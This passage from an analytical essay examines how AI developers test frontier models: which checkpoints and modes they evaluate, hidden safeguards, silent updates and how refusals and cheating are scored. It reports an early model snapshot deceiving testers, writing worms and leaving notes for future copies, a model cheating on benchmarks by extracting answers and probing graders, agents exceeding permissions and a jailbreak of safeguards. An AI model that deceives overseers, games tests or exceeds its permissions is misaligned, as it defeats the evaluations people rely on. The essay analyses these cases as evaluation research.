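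### Claude Opus 4 and its snapshots

The following month, Anthropic described a more thorough procedure in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It tested several snapshots of each model with ordinary safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidates, and generally ran every test on each one. No snapshot was best at everything, as some did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. To decide on safeguards, Anthropic compiled the scores from every snapshot into one internal report for its chief executive, its board and others who oversee the decision.

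This amounts to widening the search for the model's best performance. If $s(c, e)$ is the score of checkpoint $c$ under elicitation method $e$, the quantity of interest becomes

$$C = \max_{c,\, e} s(c, e)$$

Every checkpoint is included because they share a base model. If one can do something dangerous, a bit more training could probably bring out the same ability in the others.

The public system card contains less than the internal report. Unless otherwise noted, its results come from the final models, so readers usually can't see whether another snapshot scored higher. For one of two long virology tasks, however, Anthropic published the best performance across snapshots (0.720 for Opus 4 and 0.635 for Sonnet 4). Sonnet 4's score was a composite because the main model refused part of the task, and Anthropic used a helpful-only version for that part.

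In one important test of Sonnet 4, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, and those who also had the Sonnet 4 snapshot scored 42%. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if a model multiplied the score by no more than 2.8. Opus 4 multiplied it by 2.53, which Anthropic thought was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. The Sonnet 4 snapshot multiplied it by 1.70.

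Anthropic expected that testing an older snapshot would not change its decision, and the size of the gap supports that. To match Opus 4, the final Sonnet 4 would have had to raise its group's average from 42% to 63%. To reach the limit of 2.8, it would have had to raise the average to 70%, well above what people achieved with Opus 4, the stronger model. The groups were so small that the averages are uncertain, but late post-training alone would be unlikely to close a gap of 21 points. Anthropic also disclosed the use of the older snapshot next to the result, so readers could take it into account.

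### The warning from Apollo Research

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4. According to the Claude 4 card, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some tests it tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

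Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of it to early snapshots obeying almost any instruction in the system prompt, the text a business writes to set up the model for its customers. In most of its tests, Apollo used system prompts that told the model to pursue some goal no matter what. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes, because it didn't believe the omission was the only cause.

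The changes seem to have worked. In one set of tests, the system prompt told the model to do things like help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. But Anthropic had no results from running Apollo's tests on the final model. It used its own similar scenarios to conclude that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other models on the market.

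Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's advice, which it could have withheld, and it had a specific explanation for what had gone wrong. But it should also have had Apollo test the model again after the fix. When an outside group reports a problem and only the developer checks the fix, readers have to trust the developer on the very point the outside group was supposed to check. The lack of a retest didn't affect the level of safeguards for Opus 4, because Anthropic based that decision on what the model could do.

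### Testing and retraining until the model passes

Repeated testing is less informative if the developer also uses the results to guide training. Soon after the Claude 4 card was published, a critic described Anthropic's process as running the same tests on successive snapshots, adjusting the training until the model passes most of them, and then releasing it. Any model released under such a rule will pass most of the tests, so its results reveal little about why it passed. Training may have removed the fault, but the model may instead have learned to behave well only in the situations the tests cover, or it may recognise the tests and hide its intentions.

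Some arithmetic shows how much this weakens a pass. Suppose that a share $q$ of candidate models are sound, that a sound model passes with probability $a$, and that a faulty one passes with probability $b$. Then

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)\,b}$$

If $q = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, a pass raises the chance that the model is sound from 50% to 90%. The first candidate to pass still has a 90% chance of being sound, however many failed before it, if the developer throws away each failure and starts afresh without using the results.

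Snapshots of one model are different because they tend to share the same faults. If a faulty model gets five independent tries, its chance of passing at least once rises from 10% to $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. A sound model is then almost certain to pass at least once, and the chance that a model with at least one pass is sound drops to about 71%. Training on the test can lower that chance further. If faulty models learn to pass 60% of the time, a model that passes has only a 60% chance of being sound.

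Training may also fix the fault. Suppose it raises the share of sound models to 80% but also raises the pass rate of faulty ones to 60%. A model that passes is then 86% likely to be sound, but 80 of those percentage points come from assuming that the training worked, and the test adds only six.

Researchers who co-wrote the Claude 4 card replied that the critic had misdescribed their process. They hadn't trained hard against the behavioural tests, and many of those tests involved people or programs that changed their approach as the model changed. When they had used one test heavily in training, they gave more weight to others. They admitted that they hadn't held any test back completely until the end. One of them also conceded that adaptive testing has the same problem, because a developer can keep training until its best testers stop finding faults. Their main defence was that the behavioural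 tests had never been meant to prove Opus 4 safe. They thought it was safe to release because it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

That defence relies on the capability tests, where the critic's argument is weaker. Developers rarely train a model to be bad at biology, although training it to refuse can lower its scores while leaving its knowledge intact. Testing a helpful-only model is a check on that effect. Testing many snapshots makes a rule-out more cautious if the developer counts the highest score. It becomes selective only if the developer counts the lowest score or keeps testing until a snapshot scores below the threshold.

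For behaviour, the best remedy is to keep some tests out of training. OpenAI did this in part with GPT-6 Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that it hadn't used to produce training data. Six days after publishing the card, it also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and warned that seeing no failures doesn't prove that the model is reliable in other settings. Held-out tests lose their value with use, because once the developer trains the model to fix a failure on one, that test has begun to guide training too.

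### When the helpful-only model scores lower

A helpful-only model sometimes scores lower than the standard one, even though it has the same base model and no refusals to lower its score. On the first of Anthropic's long virology tasks, the final versions of both Claude models beat their helpful-only variants. The final Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model had reached the threshold. If Anthropic had tested only the helpful-only variant, it would have published a lower figure.

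OpenAI published both kinds of score for Astra on four of its biology tests for the Critical threshold, one of which it was retiring.

| Test | Standard Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to the SHP2 protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses and DNA loops (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
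| Protein binding (retired) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

Neither version comes near a threshold, so the choice between them didn't affect the verdict, but it affects how fast the models seem to be improving. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.30 on the SHP2 test, so Astra's gain is twice as large with the standard version as with the helpful-only one. On the coronavirus test Sol scored 0.43, so standard Astra appears slightly worse than Sol and helpful-only Astra slightly better. OpenAI counted the higher of the two Astra scores on the SHP2 test, which is a suitable approach for showing that a model is below a threshold.

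The helpful-only version may score lower because the extra training that removes refusals damages other skills, or because it misses some late improvements. Small differences like those in the table may also be due to chance. Removing refusals makes little difference on a test that doesn't provoke them, and Anthropic found that most of the threshold tests it sampled were so dry and technical that even its standard models answered them. The training also doesn't always remove refusals completely. On one biology test, the helpful-only Opus 4's reasoning included plans to withhold detail for safety reasons in about 2% of the transcripts that showed its extended reasoning.

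Outside testers now work with several versions too. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, a helpful-only checkpoint and two versions with safeguards. The pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology questions, excluding those it refused. Like OpenAI's own score for Astra, that is so far above the bar that the difference between versions hardly matters. It could matter more on another of SecureBio's knowledge tests, where the pre-release checkpoint scored 61.6% and Sol scored 67.6%. OpenAI made clear which version produced these scores, unlike in the first o1 card. But its account of SecureBio's work didn't explain how the pre-release checkpoint differed from the released model, so a reader can't tell whether the final Astra would also have scored below Sol.

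### When an earlier result can stand for the release

If an earlier checkpoint reached a threshold, the developer should normally treat the released model as having reached it too, because the ability probably remains even if later training has made it harder to bring out. To conclude otherwise, the developer would need to show that the earlier score was a mistake, for example because the test's answers had leaked.

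A result below the threshold needs more support before it can carry over. The base model should be the same, and the developer should list what has changed since. None of the changes should affect whatever held the old score down. The developer should then run at least a random sample of the same test on both versions. If $s_{\text{old}}$ is the earlier checkpoint's score, $\Delta$ is the release version's gain on the sample (or zero if it did worse), $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for chance and $T$ is the indicative threshold, the old result can stand if

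$$s_{\text{old}} + \Delta + \varepsilon < T$$

The hacking results for o1 would fail this rule, because OpenAI had improved the skill whose weakness it blamed for the low scores but published no comparison of the two versions. The Sonnet 4 trial also lacks a direct comparison, but repeating it would have meant recruiting new volunteers. The developer can instead estimate $\Delta$ from cheaper tests it ran on both versions, and the gap is wide enough to allow for error in the estimate. Automated tests don't require volunteers, so the developer should rerun them on the release version.

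Developers should not apply any behavioural results from an earlier version to the released model if they have changed its safety training since the test. Apollo's warning about deception in the early Opus 4 snapshot didn't show whether the final model was deceptive, and a clean result wouldn't have either. If an outside group found the original problem, it should repeat the test on the version that the developer intends to release.

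## Releases, modes and updates that the published tests do not cover

Even after a developer chooses a final checkpoint, the weights are only one part of what people use. *The name is not the model*, a LessWrong post, lists the others: the system prompt, the filters, the sampling settings (which control how random answers are) and the route a request takes to the computers that run the model. The post compares two routes to a model with the same name. On one route, the model justified about one refusal in ten by citing a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in its logged prompt, while on the other it never did. A user can't tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden layer of the service supplied it.

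Some products combine several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI keeps training the router on how people use the product, and smaller models take over when a user reaches a usage limit. A score for one of these models therefore applies only to some of the answers a user receives.

More computing time or better tools can lift performance above the published score, which weakens a developer's conclusion that the model is below a capability threshold. Filters and weaker fallback models lower the performance that users see, so outsiders who test the public product may underestimate what the model could do without these restrictions. An update released after the report can raise the model's performance or lower what users see.

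### Pro modes

OpenAI sells a "Pro" setting for many of its reasoning models. It uses the same underlying model with parallel test-time compute, meaning the model works on a problem several times at once. OpenAI hasn't published the full method, but outsiders generally assume that the system compares the attempts and returns the best one. If eight independent attempts each have a 20% chance of success, at least one will succeed 83% of the time, but the Pro setting would only match that rate if it always recognised a correct answer among the eight.

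When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3 because the two used the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the o1 card for reporting tests of an earlier checkpoint, wanted o3-pro's own scores on the charts.

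Two months later, with GPT-5, OpenAI gave a reason for not rerunning its safety tests on the Pro setting. It called the results for the standard reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, "strong proxies" for Pro. It made an exception for biology, where GPT-5 Thinking was near the High threshold and parallel computing could raise some scores. This rule is sensible because extra computing is most likely to change a verdict when the standard score is already close to the threshold.

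The dispute arose again in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together. It published the *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) but no separate card for Pro. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), the researcher Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world, or state of the art (SOTA), at several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They said they could find no public safety tests of it.

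They had noticed the gap by accident, when they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did much better than they expected. It scored 78.3% without tools on questions about scientific figures, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored with tools, and OpenAI had released it eight weeks before Opus 4.6. They found no published safety results to compare with their own. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's filters covered it too, but they worried that researchers would get a false picture of what the best systems could do.

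A commenter replied that Pro was probably the Thinking model with software around it, and that OpenAI seemed to regard any such setup as safe if the underlying model was. Outsiders can build something similar by querying the standard model many times and asking a model to choose the best response. The authors corrected their post and admitted that others had raised the issue before them. But they pointed out that OpenAI had made an exception for GPT-5 in biology, and that outsiders couldn't check whether GPT-5.4 needed the same exception.

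The commenter's argument works only if the tests of the underlying model included comparable methods. A few of OpenAI's tests did. In its capture-the-flag hacking tests of that period, a model got credit for a challenge if it solved it at least once in 12 attempts, and in its simulated networks, one success in 16 trials counted as a pass. Those scores already include much of what parallel computing could add. But OpenAI scored other tests on single attempts. Leaving out a setting that it sells to customers is hard to justify on those tests, because its framework commits it to testing with the highest-capability settings available.

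In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published a month later, OpenAI again treated the standard results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, not counting refusals as successes, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. If the test had 60 questions, as it did when OpenAI later ran it on Astra, Pro beat the baseline by one question. OpenAI mentioned Pro's score in a sentence but left it off the chart.

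On a set of biochemistry problems, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro scored 39.26%, which were 1.35 and 8.29 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking. Both gains were below the 30% jump that OpenAI had decided beforehand would call for further investigation. The standard model was therefore an adequate proxy for Pro on the biochemistry problems but not on the laboratory test, although the two models differ only in the computing they use.

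These results didn't change the verdict, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology. A missing Pro score matters more where the developer rules a threshold out. OpenAI ruled out High for AI self-improvement, and its written discussion of those tests covers only standard GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, where it ruled out Critical, OpenAI did use setups with large amounts of computing. The UK AI Security Institute also found that the model's hacking performance was still improving at the institute's limits of 50 million tokens per attempt on short tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

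OpenAI has continued to offer the setting. The Next Web (2026) reported that paying customers would also get a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra. A Pro score would be most informative on Astra's Critical-level biology test of predicting virus-shell packaging, where the standard model scored 0.528 against an indicative threshold of 0.600. The rule for carrying over a result from an earlier checkpoint also works between modes, if the developer runs a sample of the test in both.

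### Models released before their reports

A developer can also release a model before publishing any report on it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter document of the same kind as a system card, about three weeks later. Google had described the release as experimental and said that documentation would follow, but people were already using the model, and the label didn't make it less capable. Late publication also leaves readers unsure whether the developer finished its threshold tests before the release.

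By early March 2026, Google had published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Mahajan and his co-author used Google's published scores in their comparison with GPT-5.4 Pro. Those scores came from ordinary product benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities. Google's cloud service offers model names that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. Google can move a customer who uses one of these names to a new version without the customer changing anything, and the card for the old version then no longer describes the model that customer is using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which examines how well nine AI providers disclose changes after release, ranked Google fourth, with 18 points out of 37.

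### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that one paragraph in the 319-page system card described a safeguard against using the model for advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When Anthropic's systems detected such a request, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful without telling the user. Anthropic openly passed flagged biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

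Readers of the card could learn that the safeguard existed, but nobody could tell when it had affected a particular answer. This was a serious problem for anyone testing Fable 5's ability to do AI research. Let $c$ be the model's score without interference, $b$ the share of tasks on which the safeguard acts and $d$ the score on those tasks. If the tasks are otherwise similar, the tester observes

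$$s = (1 - b)\,c + b\,d$$

An observed score of 60% could mean that the model can do 60% of the tasks and the safeguard never acted, or that the model can do 80% of them and the safeguard spoiled a quarter of its answers. A tester who doesn't know $b$ or $d$ can't tell these cases apart.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure describes ordinary use, but a test of AI research ability consists largely of the kind of request the safeguard was meant to catch. An outside group using the public model to check Anthropic's conclusions about automated research could have found reassuringly low scores that were partly due to the safeguard.

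One argument for hiding a safeguard is that people who see each block can reword their requests until one gets through. Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the companies most willing to break its terms. Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

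Anthropic soon told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic announced through its developer account on 11 June that flagged requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 from that week, and that users would see each fallback.

When Fable 5 visibly falls back to a weaker model, testers can separate the two models' answers, though doing so can take some care. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer-based work. It sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task, and the notice appeared in a separate log entry rather than in the response. The testers found the switches and compared models separately on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone.

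When a safeguard visibly blocks a task, the tester knows that a result is missing but not what it would have been. Outside testers need a version without the safeguard to measure the model's ability on blocked tasks. For this reason, OpenAI gave the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. Independent researchers who use the public product rarely get such access.

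### Matching a published test to the model in use

Outsiders learned of both Pro modes and Fable 5's safeguard from documents the developers had published. Unannounced changes are harder to find. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined whether outsiders could connect a safety test to the system a provider was running. It covered the public documentation of 13 providers, of which seven develop models and six host them.

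The audit had three criteria. The provider must identify the exact version it tested. Its API, the interface through which customers' software calls the model, must show which version is answering. The provider must also explain which changes in behaviour lead it to repeat its tests or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers met all three criteria.

The audit also included four small experiments on running systems. The first examined answers in which a model steers a request somewhere safer without refusing it, which a count of refusals would miss. The second compared DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, across endpoints, the addresses customers use to reach it. The third compared responses in different languages within a single deployment, and the fourth tracked responses over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour could vary in all four respects.

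The experiments don't show what caused the variation. A model may behave differently in two languages because of its training, even if the system hasn't changed. A difference between endpoints might come from the host's settings, a filter or another version of the weights. The document audit is also limited, because a provider could keep excellent internal records and still fail it by not publishing them. However, someone judging a threshold disclosure can't use unpublished records.

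Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result with a longer questionnaire. They scored nine developers on 29 questions and found an average of 16.4 points out of 37, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Anthropic scored 20. One person did the scoring and a co-author then checked the evidence, so differences of a point or two shouldn't carry much weight. The findings on individual questions are more useful:

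| What the provider publishes | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names in the API | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can fix to one version | 5 |
| A central list showing which version each general name stands for | 2 |
| A way to verify that the model answering is the one tested | 0 |

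Much of the confusion arises because providers use one general name for successive models. DeepSeek, for example, has offered several models under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Setting the randomness to zero makes one version's answers more consistent, but it doesn't stop the provider from replacing that version. Outsiders might try to detect changes by testing regularly, but six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it by prohibiting some competitive uses.

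Even government testers can't always check the final system. Before the release of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked.

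### When an update needs new tests

Retesting everything after each small change would be expensive, so developers need a way to decide which updates matter. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure or retesting: a change in capability, a drift in behaviour and a change to a system component. Existing rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining those terms.

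*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple measure of drift. The developer keeps a fixed set of requests, runs it on each new version, and records whether the system answers, declines, passes the request to a person or authorises an action. If $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of requests being sampled, the drift between two versions is

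$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

A drift of 2% means the system handled 2% of the requests differently. The change may be an improvement, so drift only shows which requests to inspect. *RADE* also recommends a fresh set of unfamiliar requests for each update.

This measure would have missed Fable 5's original safeguard. The model still answered, so the recorded outcome would have been the same with or without the safeguard, and the drift would have been zero. *RADE* therefore pairs the measure with a check on whether the answers are correct. Detection also depends on which requests are tested. If a change affects 0.03% of ordinary traffic, a tester would need about 10,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. The tester would be more likely to find the change with a much smaller set of requests aimed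 at AI research.

Testing a model before an update can't replace testing it afterwards. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference, proves that tests of a model's visible responses cannot guarantee that it will stay aligned after an update. The result applies to how a model behaves, not to whether it has dangerous skills.

### Addenda and change logs

A developer can correct or extend a report without starting again. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card the day after publishing it, to describe safeguards for the API. The list of documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes an addendum to the Astra card for a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and another for an October update to GPT-6 Luna. The Astra card also begins with a dated change log:

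| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Clarified its alignment tests, rewrote a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, and removed a chart |
| 22 September | Corrected Astra's scores on a health test, added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and noted changes to some alignment tests |
| 29 September | Added an appendix on dots, personal agents that run on Astra |

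According to this log, the health scores changed because OpenAI had misconfigured the test. But the entry doesn't give the old scores beside the new ones, so readers need a saved copy of the card to see how much the scores changed. OpenAI handled the alignment tests better. When it revised five of them, it ran Astra on the new versions and published those scores as well.

The appendix on Sol and Luna also uses results from one set of tests as a proxy for another. OpenAI didn't run its Critical-level biology tests on Luna because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test. This is reasonable, but models don't always rank in the same order on different sets of tests. GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on two of the four Critical-level tests (0.534 against 0.528 on one, and 0.463 against 0.45 on the other). Both models were below the thresholds,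 so the difference didn't affect the conclusion in this case.

The dots appendix shows that an addendum can be useful but incomplete. Dots use the same model as Astra, but each has its own cloud computer, can keep working for long periods and can delegate tasks to other agents. OpenAI reran many of its alignment and safeguard tests under these conditions. In one test, a dot had to remember its permissions while working through a series of related tasks. When OpenAI raised the number of intervening tasks from five to ten, the share of runs flagged for exceeding them rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the violations were severe, but a test with only a few tasks would have understated how often they occurred.

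OpenAI carried over Astra's dangerous-capability ratings in biology and cybersecurity to dots and reported no new tests. This is harmless in cybersecurity, where Astra already has the highest rating. It is less reliable in biology, because one route to the Critical level is completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention, and an agent that works for days and manages other agents might get further than the tested setup. The same concern applies to AI self-improvement, where OpenAI had ruled out the High level for Astra, but the capability assessment for dots doesn't mention that area. Running some of the longer biology and self-improvement tests in the dots harness would show whether Astra's ratings still hold.

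## Scoring the answers: refusals, attempts, harnesses and graders

The same answers can pass or fail a test depending on how the developer scores them. One of OpenAI's four High-level biology tests covers tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up in the laboratory or from colleagues and rarely write down. OpenAI wrote its 60 questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly beat the 80% bar. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on this test, or 90.00% with refusals counted as successes.

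### Three ways to score a refusal

OpenAI published percentages, not counts, but on a 60-question test they imply that Astra answered 38 questions correctly, got 6 wrong and declined 16. (The 16 include "safe completions", in which a model replies but leaves out the part that would answer the question.) If $N$ is the number of questions, $c$ the number correct and $r$ the number refused, there are three obvious scores, and they always fall in the same order:

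$$\frac{c}{N} \;\leq\; \frac{c}{N-r} \;\leq\; \frac{c+r}{N}$$

Astra's scores under the three rules are 38 out of 60 (63.3%), 38 out of 44 (86.4%) and 54 out of 60 (90%). It fails under the first rule and passes under the other two.

Each rule implies an assumption about how Astra would have answered the 16 questions it refused. The raw score counts them all as wrong, and OpenAI's adjusted score counts them all as right. SecureBio leaves refusals out of the scores on its own tests. Doing that here would amount to assuming that Astra would have done as well on the refused questions as on the ones it answered. That may not be true, since a model is most likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those could be harder or easier than the rest.

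Astra would have needed to answer 10 of the 16 questions correctly to reach 80%. Random guessing among four choices would have produced about 4 correct answers. OpenAI could replace the assumption with a measurement by giving these questions to a helpful-only version, as it did for most of its Critical-level biology tests.

The choice of rule affects the other three High-level tests less:

| Test | Bar | Raw score | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
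|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% |

OpenAI published the raw and adjusted scores, and the column between them is calculated from those two. Astra passes two of the four tests on raw scores and three under each of the other two rules. The only test it fails under every rule is ProtocolQA, in which a model must find the error in a published laboratory procedure.

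### Cautious for a rule-out, misleading about progress

OpenAI's rule works well for showing that a model is below a bar, where the worry is that refusals have hidden what the model knows. On ProtocolQA, Astra would have fallen short of 54% even if it had known the answer to every question it declined. The rule also prevents a developer from lowering a score by training the model to refuse more. But it depends on detecting the refusals. OpenAI uses automated probes for this, and any refusal they miss counts as a wrong answer.

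The same rule is a poor way to measure progress, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra's raw score on TroubleshootingBench was 48.44%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 48.0%, but its adjusted score of 63.46% makes the improvement look large. OpenAI said Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributed the very large jumps mostly to safety training.

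Whether a newer model looks better or worse than an older one can even depend on the scoring rule. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI reports that an older model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% raw and 83.8% adjusted. Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 on the raw measure and about six points higher on the adjusted one. A chart in the Sol card showed GPT-5.4's raw score, which is below the bar, beside adjusted scores for newer models. OpenAI explained this in the text, but readers who looked only at the chart would have seen a jump across the bar that was partly due to the change in scoring.

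Each score needs a label saying how refusals were counted. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, scored 79.2% on the tacit-knowledge test, but it didn't say how it had treated refusals. That score is half a question below the pass mark. If it is a raw score, counting a single refusal as a success would turn the fail into a pass. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Sol as High anyway, so the classification didn't depend on how refusals were counted.

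The missing label matters more for GPT-6 Luna, because OpenAI skipped the Critical-level biology tests on the basis of Luna's low High-level scores. On the three High-level tests with published scores for both models, Luna scored 6 to 9 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals lowered Astra's scores by 4 to 27 points on the four High-level tests. If Luna's scores are raw and it refused more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, refusals could account for much of the gap. Luna may well have refused more often, since in a separate check it responded safely to 96.2% of dual-use biology prompts, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

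OpenAI uses different rules again when it compares its models with a competitor's. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, handles refusals by Anthropic's Fable models in three ways. On a health test, OpenAI replaced Fable 5.1's refusals with answers from Claude Opus 5. It left Fable out of three science tests because the model refused most of the questions. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, it used scores from Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Each choice is defensible, but a reader who missed the footnotes would not know that neighbouring tables handle refusals differently.

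### Scoring attempts in which the model cheats

Cheating creates a similar problem, because when a model succeeds by cheating, evaluators can't tell whether it could have succeeded honestly. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to check its work.

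METR got its 71-hour estimate of Sol's time horizon by discarding those attempts. It usually counts them as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs.

OpenAI made a similar choice in PostTrainBench Lite, a test it uses for its self-improvement threshold. A model has five hours to improve a small language model through further training. An AI judge looks for invalid strategies, such as training on the test questions, and OpenAI scores those trials zero. This is a sensible way to discourage cheating, but it assumes that the model would have achieved nothing by honest means, which is the opposite of OpenAI's rule for refusals. Because OpenAI concluded that Astra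 was below the High threshold in this area, the cautious approach would be to report how many trials received a zero and what the score would be without them.

### One attempt or several

A score also depends on how many tries the model gets and how the developer combines them. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single try, often averaged over several runs. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. For a task that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent try,

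$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI set no bar for this test, but Sol would have reached a 60% bar, and Astra a 90% bar, only when allowed four attempts.

The benefit of extra attempts varies with the model and the test. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts, according to the formula. The real figure was much lower, so there must have been many tasks that Sol almost never solves. The formula alone therefore can't be used to convert a pass@1 score into a pass@4 score.

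The right measure depends on whether the person misusing the model can tell which attempt worked. A hacker can usually tell quickly, because the attack either gives access or doesn't, so pass@k is often realistic. It is less realistic if failed attempts alert the defenders. OpenAI gave this as one reason for using pass@1, averaged over three runs, on CVE-Bench, its former test of attacks on web applications. A novice with four laboratory procedures might need weeks to find out which is right, so pass@4 would overstate how much the model had helped.

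A third method takes the model's most common answer. OpenAI labels GPT-6 Sol's tacit-knowledge score "cons@32", which usually means a consensus of 32 tries. A user can find the consensus without knowing the right answer. Using it tends to help on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any other, and to hurt on questions where it gives a particular wrong answer more often. For example, if a model picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time, its consensus answer will usually be right, although most of its individual answers are wrong. OpenAI doesn't explain how it scores a question that the model refuses on some tries and answers on others.

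ExploitBench scores models more generously than any of these methods. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and divides an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. The score counts every step the model completes in any of five attempts. If one attempt completes six steps and another completes two different ones, the model gets credit for eight, although neither attempt completed eight. If any attempt runs the attacker's code, the model gets credit for all 16.

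### Harnesses and limits

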